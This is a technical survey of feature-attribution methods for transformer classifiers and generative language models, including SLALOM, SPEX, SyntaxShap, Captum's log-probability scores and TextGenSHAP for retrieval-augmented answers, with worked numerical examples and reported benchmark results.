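A transformer combines tokens through attention. In a model with one layer, the classifier reads its answer from a single position, which receives a weighted average of vectors, one for each token. The weights come from the softmax function, which takes the exponential of a raw score for each token and divides it by the total, so the weights always sum to 1. The rest of the network computes the output from this average and from the token at the reading position. Now take a text that consists of one word repeated k times:

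1. All k tokens are the same, so they have the same vector and the same raw score.
2. The softmax gives each token a weight of 1/k.
3. The average of k identical vectors is that same vector, whatever k is.
4. The rest of the network therefore gets the same input for every k, and the output never changes.
5. In an additive model, the k-th copy changes the output by its weight. The two models can agree only if that weight is zero for every copy after the first.

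The same argument applies to every word in the vocabulary, so a one-layer transformer can match an additive model only if its output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

Adding more layers doesn't change this. After the first layer, every position holds the same vector, and that vector does not depend on k. The second layer therefore starts from the same situation as the first, and the same holds for each later layer. In models like GPT-2, where a token can only use information from itself and earlier tokens, position i averages i identical vectors with weights of 1/i, which gives the same result.

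### How far the proof reaches

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which mark each token's position. With them, two copies of "perfect" no longer have identical vectors. The proof also treats BERT's special classification token as an ordinary token. In practice, BERT puts this token at the start of every text, and its share of the attention shrinks as the text grows, so the average does change with k.

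Leemann and colleagues reply that a network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and there are far too many texts for a network of realistic size to do so. This argument is weaker than the proof, because a network need not handle each text separately. If a transformer attends equally to all tokens, it computes the average of their weights, and multiplying that average by the text's length gives the sum, which is the additive model's output. A transformer with some signal of length could therefore approximate an additive model by learning one multiplication. Experiments would be needed to find out whether trained models do this.

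The main experiment used artificial texts of up to 30 words, drawn from a vocabulary of ten. Each word had a fixed weight, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and the sum of the weights set the log-odds of the label. Leemann and colleagues trained unmodified versions of BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and GPT-2 on these texts, then tested them on texts that repeated "perfect" an increasing number of times. The true log-odds rose by 1.5 with each repetition, but the models' outputs stayed almost constant, regardless of the number of layers. A simple network without attention followed the increase fairly well.

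These test texts are extreme, since "perfect" made up only a twentieth of the training words. On new texts of the ordinary kind, which are a fairer test, a linear model fitted to the outputs of two-layer transformers had a mean squared error of 0.28 for BERT and 0.25 for GPT-2, in squared log-odds. The log-odds that generated the labels have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs vary about as much, one weight per word still accounts for most of the variation on typical texts and fails most on unusual ones.

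### Two scores per token

SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model) copies the averaging step. Each token gets a value u, which is the log-odds it would produce alone, and an importance s, which sets how much it counts beside other tokens:

F(t) = Σ αᵢ u(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ)).

Only differences in importance matter, so the method fixes their sum.

This form better fits the outputs of a four-layer BERT from the artificial experiment. The model's log-odds were 2.5 for "perfect", 2.5 for "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", −2.5 for "worst worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect". To match the first four numbers, an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of 0 when it is the second word, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". SLALOM with values of 2.5 and −2.6 and equal importances predicts their average, −0.05.

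Suppose "the" has a value of 1 and "perfect" a value of 2.5, and the greater importance of "perfect" gives it nine times the weight. "The perfect" then scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.35. Deleting "the" raises the score to 2.5, even though "the" has a positive value, because the word was pulling the weighted average down.

Leemann and colleagues derive a single score from SLALOM for ranking tokens, u × exp(s), but this score can have the wrong sign. Their derivative for a slight reduction in a token's presence is proportional to exp(s) × (u − F), where F is the output for the whole text. The two agree only when F is zero. In the example, u × exp(s) is positive for "the", while the derivative is negative.

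A weighted average also always lies between the smallest and largest values in it. In the "not good film" example, the log-odds are about −0.4 for "not", 2.2 for "good" and −1.4 for "not good". SLALOM cannot get −1.4 by averaging −0.4 and 2.2, whatever importance it gives each word. It can describe how a strong word outweighs weak ones, but not how negation reverses a word's meaning.

### SLALOM on real reviews

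Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM in two ways. SLALOM-eff runs the classifier on random pairs of tokens from the text, which is fast because the inputs are short. SLALOM-fidel runs it on copies of the text with up to five tokens removed. With 5,000 samples, an explanation took 2.0 seconds with SLALOM-eff, 3.8 with SLALOM-fidel, 3.9 with LIME and 11.6 with Kernel SHAP.

The faithfulness test removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and compared each method's predicted change in output with the actual change. SLALOM-fidel's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network. SHAP, LIME and the other single-score methods had similar, much larger errors. Some of SLALOM-fidel's lead may come from its fitting, which also used texts with only a few tokens removed.

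SLALOM's advantage disappeared when only the ranking of the tokens mattered. In a deletion test on IMDB film reviews, the average result over three models was 0.868 for SHAP, 0.866 for SLALOM-fidel and 0.731 for LIME, where higher is better. On Yelp restaurant reviews, SHAP reached 0.854, SLALOM-eff 0.801 and SLALOM-fidel 0.687. One score per word can therefore identify the important words even when it poorly predicts how much the output will change.

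The second score has a practical use. In a case study on a BERT model for IMDB reviews, SLALOM gave high importance and strongly negative values to words such as "anyway", "somehow" and "probably". Leemann and colleagues added a few such words to a review and made other small edits, which changed its label from positive to negative but left its content essentially unchanged.

### What remains of the Shapley scores

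Shapley values are still defined in these cases, and efficiency still holds. For example, the BERT model returns 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect". If it returns 0 for an empty text, each word in "perfect perfect" gets a score of 1.25, and the two scores correctly sum to 2.5. But a reader who subtracts one word's score to predict the output without that word gets 1.25, while the model still returns 2.5.

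The same division explains another result from the artificial data. Each "perfect" had a true weight of 1.5, but Kernel SHAP's scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. The output was almost constant, so each word's share shrank as the number of words grew. Leemann and colleagues count this as a failure of the explanation because it doesn't recover the rule behind the data. But the transformers had not learned that rule, so scores that recovered it would have misdescribed them.

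The theorem also compares texts of different lengths, but many versions of SHAP keep the length fixed by replacing each hidden word with a mask token. At a fixed length, a transformer that attends equally to all tokens can be exactly additive. Whether transformers are additive on masked texts therefore has to be measured, and *SPEX* measures this directly.

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) explained a DistilBERT sentiment classifier on 160 reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups. For each review, they replaced random sets of words with BERT's unknown-word token 10,000 times and measured how well each explanation predicted the classifier's output. They report R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average output, and negative for anything worse than that. The table shows four of the length groups.

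| Words in the review | SHAP | LIME | Banzhaf | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 64–127 | −1.17 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 256–511 | −6.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The Banzhaf value, like the Shapley value, averages a word's effect over all coalitions, but it weights them equally. Although it does not satisfy efficiency, it is the best additive fit to random coalitions, which this test uses. LIME and Banzhaf also give one score per word and reach an R² of about 0.6 even on long reviews, so SHAP's much lower results come from its particular scores rather than from the one-score format.

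Kernel SHAP trails LIME partly because it gives little weight to texts with about half their words hidden, which make up most of the test. It trails even on the shortest reviews, where sampling error should be small because there are at most 32,768 coalitions and each explanation used 16,000 to 21,500 model calls. Sampling error probably adds to the problem on longer reviews. Standard versions of DistilBERT read at most 512 tokens, so the last row deserves less weight than the others. Kang and colleagues find the decline unsurprising, since Shapley values are efficient by design but not faithful.

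### Scores for groups of words

The last column of the table points to another remedy, which is to keep the game and report more of it. An interaction index gives scores to groups of words as well as single words. The starting point is the Möbius transform, which isolates what a group S adds beyond all its smaller subgroups:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every T contained in S.

For "not good film", this gives the amounts that Shapley's proof splits up, including the −0.6 for "not" and "good" together. Adding these amounts to the value of the empty text reproduces the classifier's output for every coalition, which the single scores could not do.

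The full transform has 2^n terms, so researchers usually stop at a chosen group size. The Shapley–Taylor index for pairs keeps m for single words and gives words i and j the score

Σ 2 / [ n × C(n − 1, |S|) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

summed over every coalition S without i and j. Effects that need three or more words are shared out among the pairs. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show that a word's own effect plus half of each of its pair scores is exactly its Shapley value. The pair scores thus add detail to the Shapley explanation without contradicting it.

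The cost is the number of groups. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier indices at about 20 parts. SPEX reaches about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter. It writes the value function as

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summed over all groups T,

where F(T) is the strength of group T. If almost all of these strengths are near zero, a search can find the large ones without testing every group. SPEX chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Each important group leaves a distinctive pattern in the classifier's outputs, and the decoder reads the group's members from that pattern. The Shapley values then follow from the strengths by a short formula.

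In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-score methods gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails". SPEX identified the pair as a double negative. On the longest reviews, SPEX needed about 82 groups on average, fewer than the number of words, but about 43,000 model calls per review.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of calls about tenfold. It uses the fact that when a large group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, over 80% of the subgroups formed by dropping one member from a top-ranked group were also top-ranked. Boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX trains them on the classifier's outputs for randomly masked texts, then extracts the important groups from the trees. On four datasets,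 including IMDB reviews of 256 to 512 words, it predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one score per feature. It also kept improving with more calls after the linear model had stopped.

Group scores can also suggest why a model goes wrong. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which fits the suspicion that the model was answering the standard trolley problem instead of the modified one. One prompt can't establish this, but it is a more specific hypothesis than the single-word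 scores offered.

Both teams acknowledge that lists of groups are harder to read than one number per word. They are also harder to check against human judgement. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations used to evaluate SPEX on a question-answering dataset were flat lists that didn't record how the marked items combine. It also notes that SPEX was tested on only a handful of datasets.

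### When scores are no better than guessing

A more general objection concerns the properties used to justify Shapley values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) considers every method that is complete and linear. Complete is another name for efficient, with the average output over a set of baseline inputs as the starting value. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from a baseline to the input.

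The theorem is about what an attribution score can tell a user about the model's behaviour near the input. In recourse, for example, a person wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature, such as a credit score, would improve the output. In spurious-feature detection, a user wants to know whether the output responds at all to small changes in a feature, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

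The core of the proof uses a single feature, for which completeness fixes the score as f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Two models can have the same output at x and the same average even if one rises at x and the other falls. They then get the same score, so no rule based on the score can tell them apart. Such pairs exist for any two local behaviours, because one can adjust a flexible model far from x until its average matches. Linearity extends the argument to many features, using models that depend on only one of them. In the worst case, any test based on the scores therefore detects a behaviour no more often than it raises a false alarm.

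The theorem requires a feature that can vary continuously around x, baseline inputs outside that neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough to include the adjusted ones, as ordinary neural networks are. In SHAP on text, a word is either present or hidden, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. SHAP on text has a similar problem, though, because very different sets of effects can have the same average, as in the example where "good" scored +0.1.

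Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave as badly as the worst-case theorem allows. They used five tabular and three image datasets, but no text. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and examined 20 inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on both tasks in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

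Their alternative is to define the task first and then query the model about it directly. This can take many evaluations. They calculate that checking whether a smooth model responds to small changes in ten features takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to detect over 90% of real responses with no false alarms. Questions about a particular edit to a text take far fewer. For example, checking whether deleting "good" changes a review's label takes two classifier calls, one with the word and one without.

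## SyntaxShap and Captum: explaining the probability of a fixed text

A generative model can act as a classifier if its prompt asks for a label. The Shapley formula then applies almost unchanged because, as with a classifier, each perturbation of the prompt yields one number. This approach also works for longer answers if one fixes the answer's text and measures how likely the model is to generate it.

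### Generators used as classifiers

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to four open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models predicted whether a Polish company would go bankrupt, whether a borrower would repay a loan, and whether a finance worker in Hong Kong would fail to renew a licence. Each prompt contained one table row, written as column names and values, and a request for the probability of the outcome.

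The players are the columns of the table. SHAP's permutation explainer, which uses the sampled orders described earlier, hides a column by replacing its value with those from five typical rows and averaging the results. AlMarri and colleagues estimate that, with four orders per row, this takes about 440 model calls per row and 1.3 million for the study.

The explained output is a number that the model writes as text, such as 0.7. This number need not equal the probability the model gives to any token. SHAP can still divide it among the inputs, and efficiency then applies to the written number.

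AlMarri and colleagues used the SHAP values to check how the models explained their own predictions. They asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, and compared the answer with the correlation between that feature's values and its SHAP scores. Agreement averaged between 25% and 50%, depending on the model, where guessing would give 33%. It averaged between 29% and 57% when the prompt also asked for a reason. The models' SHAP values also had little in common with those of LightGBM, a decision-tree model trained on the data, and matched them on the direction of a feature's effect only 55% to 60% of the time.

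These results cast doubt on the models' self-explanations, but they don't show that the SHAP values are faithful. AlMarri and colleagues used SHAP as the standard without testing it, and four orders per row leave considerable sampling error. The disagreement with LightGBM proves little either way, since two models can use the same table differently.

One can also read the label's probability directly from the model. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, using Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods. They asked a model to label the review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" and put four labelled reviews in the prompt as examples. These four examples were the players. For the answer "Positive", the positive example scored −0.28 and the three negative ones −0.21, −0.04 and −0.04.

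All four examples therefore made the correct answer less likely. Their scores sum to −0.56 on Captum's default scale, the logarithm of the probability, so together they cut the probability of "Positive" to about 57% of what it was without them.

### One token from the whole vocabulary

A language model chooses the next token from its whole vocabulary, about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5, when it isn't given a list of labels. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* therefore describes a language model as a classifier. In its example, a model given the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" assigns "No" a probability of about 36%. To explain "No", one can use this probability or its logarithm as v(S). SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* treats the most likely next words as separate classes and explains each one.

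*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) also explains a single next token, but it uses grammar to choose the coalitions. A parser arranges the sentence as a dependency tree. The root is usually the main verb, and every other word is attached to the word it modifies or completes. SyntaxShap allows a coalition if it contains every word above some level of the tree, any selection of words at that level, and no words below it.

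In one example, a model continues a sentence with "wife", and SyntaxShap measures how much "husband" contributed:

1. It collects the allowed coalitions from the levels above "husband", and those from the same level that leave "husband" out.
2. It adds "husband" to each coalition and records the change in the probability of "wife".
3. It averages the changes, giving every coalition the same weight.

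A variant, SyntaxShap-W, also divides each score by the word's level, so that words near the root count for more.

The restriction reduces computation. For a balanced tree with n words and L levels, the work grows as nL × 2^(n/L), compared with n × 2^n for exact Shapley values. With 15 words and five levels, these expressions equal 600 and about 490,000, respectively.

It also costs SyntaxShap the efficiency property. Take the values of the invented review "not good film", and suppose the parser hangs "good" from "film" and "not" from "good":

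| Word | Coalitions it joins | Effects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | empty | 0 | 0 |
| good | empty; film | +0.4, +0.4 | +0.4 |
| not | empty; film; film and good | −0.1, −0.1, −0.7 | −0.3 |

The scores sum to +0.1, but the probability fell by 0.3. SyntaxShap assigns the joint effect of "not" and "good" only to "not", rather than splitting it equally between the two words. It also counts only a third of that effect, because "good" is present in just one of the three coalitions.

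SyntaxShap lacks the efficiency property because it leaves out some coalitions and weights the rest equally. In an appendix, Amara and colleagues instead attribute the loss of efficiency to the model, whose output doesn't always rise when more words are present. That can't be the reason, because the probability for "not good film" also goes up and down, and its ordinary Shapley values still sum to −0.3. SyntaxShap keeps the null player and linearity properties, and symmetry holds between words at the same level.

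Amara and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Mistral 7B on general statements, sentences from everyday stories, and pairs of sentences with and without a negation. They removed the last token of each sentence and explained the model's prediction. They then kept only the highest-scored words and measured the drop in the predicted token's probability, the total drop over the ten most likely tokens, and the share of those ten that stayed in the top ten. The table gives the total drop for the general statements when half the words remain, where lower is better.

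| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.711 | 0.572 |
| LIME | 0.689 | 0.590 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.708 | 0.546 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.760 | 0.257 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.786 | 0.283 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.350 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.674 | 0.429 |

SyntaxShap does best on Mistral, while leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values do better on GPT-2. The pattern is much the same on the other two datasets. Oddly, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values do worse than random scores on Mistral, even though both work well on GPT-2 and measure how words affect nearly the same probabilities that the test tracks. This may be because of how the methods were adapted to Mistral, so the comparison is weak evidence that using grammar makes explanations more faithful.

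Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 sentences in which Mistral ignored a negation, such as "A father is not a father". They expected the negation to get a low score, since the prediction didn't reflect it, but SyntaxShap ranked it as the most important word in over 80% of cases. They conclude that a faithful explanation can contradict human expectations. But "not" can greatly change the probability of "father" and still leave it as the most likely token, in which case "not" should get a high score.

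### Scoring a whole text

An answer usually has more than one token. Let y₁, …, y_T be the tokens of the reference output, the text that the explanation has to account for. The value function is

v(S) = Σ log p(yₜ | x_S, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where x_S is the prompt with only the parts in S left in place. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so v(S) is the logarithm of the chance that the model writes exactly this text, token for token.

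Captum computes it as follows:

1. The user supplies a reference output. Otherwise the model writes one from the full prompt, up to 25 tokens by default, always taking the most likely next token.
2. For each perturbation, the model reads the changed prompt, and Captum records the log-probability of y₁.
3. Captum appends y₁ to the prompt, even if the model now prefers another token, and records the log-probability of y₂.
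4. It continues to the end of the reference output and adds up the log-probabilities.

Since the text is already known, the model can also score all of its tokens in one pass. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* offers this as a faster option that may give slightly different numbers.

If the reference output has one token, the sum has one term, so v(S) is the log-probability of a single class, as in the classifier case but on a logarithmic scale. For longer outputs, each perturbation still yields one number, and the players, which are the parts of the prompt, stay the same. All four Shapley guarantees therefore hold.

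Each output token has its own value function, and v is the sum of these functions. Because Shapley values are linear, a prompt word's score for the whole text is the sum of its scores for the individual tokens.

Suppose a model answers the prompt "Refuse politely" with "No thanks", and each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented. Logarithms are base 2, so a change of 1 means the probability doubles or halves.

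| Words left in the prompt | p("No") | p("thanks" after "No") | Log-probabilities | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/16 | 1/8 | −4, −3 | −7 |
| Refuse | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1, −3 | −4 |
| politely | 1/16 | 1/4 | −4, −2 | −6 |
| Refuse, politely | 1/4 | 1/2 | −2, −1 | −3 |

With two words there are two orders. "Refuse" raises the log-probability of "No" by 3 when it comes first and by 2 when it comes second, so its score for "No" is 2.5. The other scores follow in the same way:

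| | "No" | "thanks" | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +2.5 | +0.5 | +3 |
| politely | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Sum | +2 | +2 | +4 |

The text is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely with the full prompt as with an empty one. "Refuse" accounts for a factor of 8 and "politely" for a factor of 2. The total for "politely" hides two opposite effects. The word makes a blunt "No" less likely but makes "thanks" more likely after "No".

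Captum can explain the plain probability instead of its logarithm, but then the scores for the tokens no longer add up to the score for the text, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The proportions also change. "Refuse" now gets 0.082 and "politely" 0.035, a ratio of 7 to 3 instead of 3 to 1.

The choice of scale can change how the prompt's tokens rank by importance. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compared rankings for the same output token based on its probability, its log-probability and its logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability. The correlations between these rankings were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 means the same order. The rankings came from gradients, not Shapley values, but an explanation of either kind should state its scale.

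Opposite effects also appear in Miglani and colleagues' main example. The prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and ends "His personal interests include". The reference output is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." "Palm Coast" scored +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These scores nearly cancel, so a single score for the whole text could make the city seem unimportant.

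These scores depend on what replaces an absent part of the prompt. Captum deletes it by default, but a prompt without a name or a city reads oddly, so Miglani and colleagues recommend substituting another plausible name or city. The score for Palm Coast then measures the effect of naming that city instead of, say, Seattle, rather than the effect of including it at all. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* also groups the city with the state, so that no perturbation pairs Seattle with Florida.

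The SHAP library also fixes the output, but it scores each token by its log-odds. These are almost the same as the log-probability for unlikely tokens but differ for likely ones, and they do not sum to the log-probability of the text.

SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* uses the method to look for stereotypes. It takes "I know many people who are Russian." as the input and "They love their vodka!" as the output. The full input raises the log-odds of "vodka" from −9.30 to −6.92, and "Russian" alone contributes +2.65. In the same position, "Italian" contributes +0.78 and "American" −0.52. Even with the full "Russian" input, the probability of "vodka" is only about 1 in 1,000, up from 1 in 11,000. The scores explain the probability of a sentence that someone chose, which the model might hardly ever write.

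Researchers still use summed log-probabilities. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, can restrict the sum to a chosen span of the response, while the model still reads the response tokens before that span. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares a response's log-probability under the full prompt with its log-probability when one prompt token could take any value. This resembles input marginalization, applied to a whole generated text.

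### One wording out of many

The log-probability of a text measures how likely one exact wording is. Suppose that deleting a word from a prompt lowers the probability of "No thanks" from 1/8 to 1/16 and raises that of "No thank you" from 1/16 to 1/8. The model is still equally likely to refuse with one of these two phrases, but v for "No thanks" falls by 1, as if the deleted word had helped produce the refusal. Scores that compare the meanings of generated texts can avoid this, but they have other problems.

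A longer text can be worded in more ways, so more of its score reflects phrasing. A single token can also dominate the score, because a logarithm has no lower limit. If an answer repeats a name that occurs only once in the prompt, hiding the name in the prompt might cut the probability of its token in the answer from a half to one in a million. That lowers v by 19, which may be more than the rest of the sentence contributes.

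The score also does not show what the model would have written instead. Without "Refuse", the log-probability of "No thanks" falls from −3 to −6. The model might now accept the offer, ask a question or write nonsense, and v would be the same in all three cases. The terms for later tokens are also somewhat artificial, since the model has to continue from a "No" that it would probably not have written. That "No" also gets no score for helping to predict "thanks".

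### Why this token and not that one

Contrastive explanations address the more specific question of why a model wrote one token and not a particular alternative. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) ask why a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" and not "crying". Many words in the prompt make both continuations likely, because both are verbs of the right form. A contrastive explanation removes this shared influence. Yin and Neubig built contrastive versions of gradient and leave-one-out scores, and found that these helped people predict which of two tokens a model would choose.

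The idea carries over to Shapley values. For a token a and an alternative b, the value function is

v(S) = log p(a | x_S) − log p(b | x_S),

and by linearity a word's score is its score for a minus its score for b. Suppose "Sorry" could also open the refusal, with a log-probability of −4 for the empty prompt, −3 with "Refuse", −4 with "politely" and −1 with both.

| | "No" | "Sorry" | "No" rather than "Sorry" |
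|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +2.5 | +2 | +0.5 |
| politely | −0.5 | +1 | −1.5 |

"Refuse" has the highest score for "No", but it hardly affects the choice between "No" and "Sorry" as the opening. "Politely" shifts that choice towards "Sorry". The user has to pick the alternative to compare against, and with whole texts there are far too many to try.

### Scoring the whole distribution

Several methods from 2026 compare the model's probabilities for all possible answers, so that nobody has to choose one token or one alternative. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

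KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log[p(w)/q(w)], summed over tokens w,

which is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and grows as q gives less probability to the tokens that p favours. If p puts all its probability on one token, the divergence reduces to −log q for that token. The log-probability of a fixed token is therefore a special case.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, apply this to models that answer questions about images. Such a model may say that a banana is yellow when the picture shows one that isn't. Their value function is

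v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S),

where p_text is the model's distribution over the answers without the image, p_S is its distribution when only the parts in S are present, and p_∅ is the same for the empty coalition. A part of the question or image gets a positive Shapley value if it pulls the model toward the answer it would give without looking.

From these values they compute a bias score for each answer. On a benchmark of such conflicts, nine models answered correctly in 96% of the cases in the lowest tenth of bias scores and 15% of those in the highest tenth. Part of this relationship comes from the benchmark itself, where the text-only answer is usually wrong, so answers close to it usually are too. The experiments cover only answers from a fixed set of options. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues propose a version for longer answers that uses the full vocabulary at each position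 of a fixed output, but they have not tested it.

*TabSHAP* (2026) uses a related measure for language models that classify rows of a table. Its v(S) is the similarity between the class probabilities for the perturbed row and the full row. A feature scores highly if it helps keep the probabilities close to those for the full row, so the score doesn't show which label the feature favours. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026), which explains text generators, uses KL divergence to measure the information lost when a token is masked. It combines this with measures of how tokens influence each other across layers and how sharply the output responds to small changes.

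When a model always writes its most likely token, hiding a source can produce a positive KL divergence without changing the text, because the probabilities can shift while the top token stays the same. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives a case with a divergence of 0.092 and no change in the answer. It also shows that if the model gives its top token a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below one half, and hiding a source changes which token it writes, the divergence at that step must be at least 2(½ − ε)². For ε = 0.1 this is 0.32.

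For longer texts, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that averages the divergence over all the tokens in a passage. The method has to match each position in the original text with one in the perturbed text, and it needs the full distribution at each. It doesn't solve the problem of paraphrase either. If the model moves from "thanks" to "thank you", the distribution changes at that position, which increases the divergence even though the meaning is the same.

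### When the interface returns only text

Scoring a fixed text requires the probabilities of its tokens, even though the model may no longer favour them, and a Shapley-value explanation requires these probabilities for at least a couple of hundred perturbations. With an open model this only takes computation, but commercial interfaces often withhold the probabilities. According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, GPT-5 and Claude return no log-probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the few most likely tokens. Such a short list is of limited help because the reference token can drop out of it when a perturbation hides an important word.

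One can still compute Shapley values from a score that is 1 if the model gives the same answer and 0 if it doesn't. This score misses any change in probability that leaves the most likely token the same. That may be acceptable for a label, but almost any perturbation will change some word in a paragraph, so nearly every score will be 0.

The SHAP library has a different fallback for models that return only text. It runs the model on each perturbed prompt, gives the resulting text to a second language model, and uses that model's log-odds for the reference output. The scores then depend on the second model as well as the model being explained.

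## TextGenSHAP: explaining answers drawn from long documents

Many question-answering systems search a large collection for relevant passages and give them to a language model, which writes a short answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A Shapley explanation of the answer would score each passage, or each word in it. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) addresses two obstacles to such explanations: nobody can list the possible answers in advance, and every model call has to process thousands of tokens.

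### Too many possible answers

A classifier can score every label on its list, but a generator with a vocabulary of V tokens can produce V^m different texts of m tokens. For V = 32,000 and m = 5, that is about 3.4 × 10^22 texts, which would take about a million years to score at a billion texts per second.

Captum avoids the problem by fixing a reference output and tracking its log-probability, but this doesn't show which other answers the model would give if some passages were missing. Enouen and colleagues instead have the model generate a new answer for every coalition. They use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so each coalition yields exactly one answer. A hundred sampled orders of ten passages produce at most 1,000 answers, and many of these are the same. Texts that never occur get a probability of zero, which has no finite logarithm, so the method uses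 probabilities rather than log-probabilities.

### Passages as voters

The scores come from voting theory. Each passage is a voter, and the model's answer is the result of the election. The score of passage i for answer y is the average over coalitions S of

[ p(y | S ∪ {i}) − p(y | S) ]₊,

where the plus sign means that decreases count as zero. With greedy decoding, each probability is 0 or 1, so the score is the share of cases in which adding the passage changes the answer to y.

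Suppose a model is asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and it can be given passage A, about Wilhelm Röntgen, and passage B, about Marie Curie. Suppose also that it gives no answer without passages, "Curie" with B alone, and "Röntgen" with A alone or with both.

| Order | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A changes the answer to "Röntgen" | B changes nothing |
| B, A | B changes the answer to "Curie" | A changes it to "Röntgen" |

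A scores 1 for "Röntgen" and B scores 0.5 for "Curie", so the explanation includes an alternative answer that the model would have given with less evidence.

Averaging over random orders gives the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value for voting games. Averaging over coalitions that include each passage with a fixed probability gives a Banzhaf value. Enouen and colleagues tried probabilities of 50% and 10%.

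Because TextGenSHAP ignores decreases, it does not satisfy efficiency. The model gives the answer "Curie" for neither the empty nor the full input, so the ordinary Shapley values for that answer, +0.5 for B and −0.5 for A, sum to zero. TextGenSHAP sets A's score to zero, which makes the sum 0.5. Ignoring decreases makes no difference in ordinary voting games, where an extra supporter never turns a win into a loss, but an extra passage can easily displace a language model's answer. The formula also violates linearity, though it keeps the symmetry and null player properties.

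### From documents to words

Ten passages of 100 words contain 1,000 words, so adding them one at a time takes 1,000 model calls for a single order. TextGenSHAP reduces this by starting with whole passages:

1. It samples orders of the passages and scores each passage.
2. It selects the passages whose scores reach a threshold, which was 10% or 30% in the speed tests.
3. It samples new orders. A selected passage now arrives one word at a time, and any other passage arrives whole.

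If two of the ten passages reach the threshold, an order has 8 + 200 = 208 steps instead of 1,000. The experiments use a version that also has a sentence level.

Because this procedure always keeps the words of a passage together, it samples Owen values, as in Partition SHAP, but its groups can have any number of members instead of two. To save computation, it does not score individual words in passages below the threshold. MExGen later used a similar coarse-to-fine approach for summaries.

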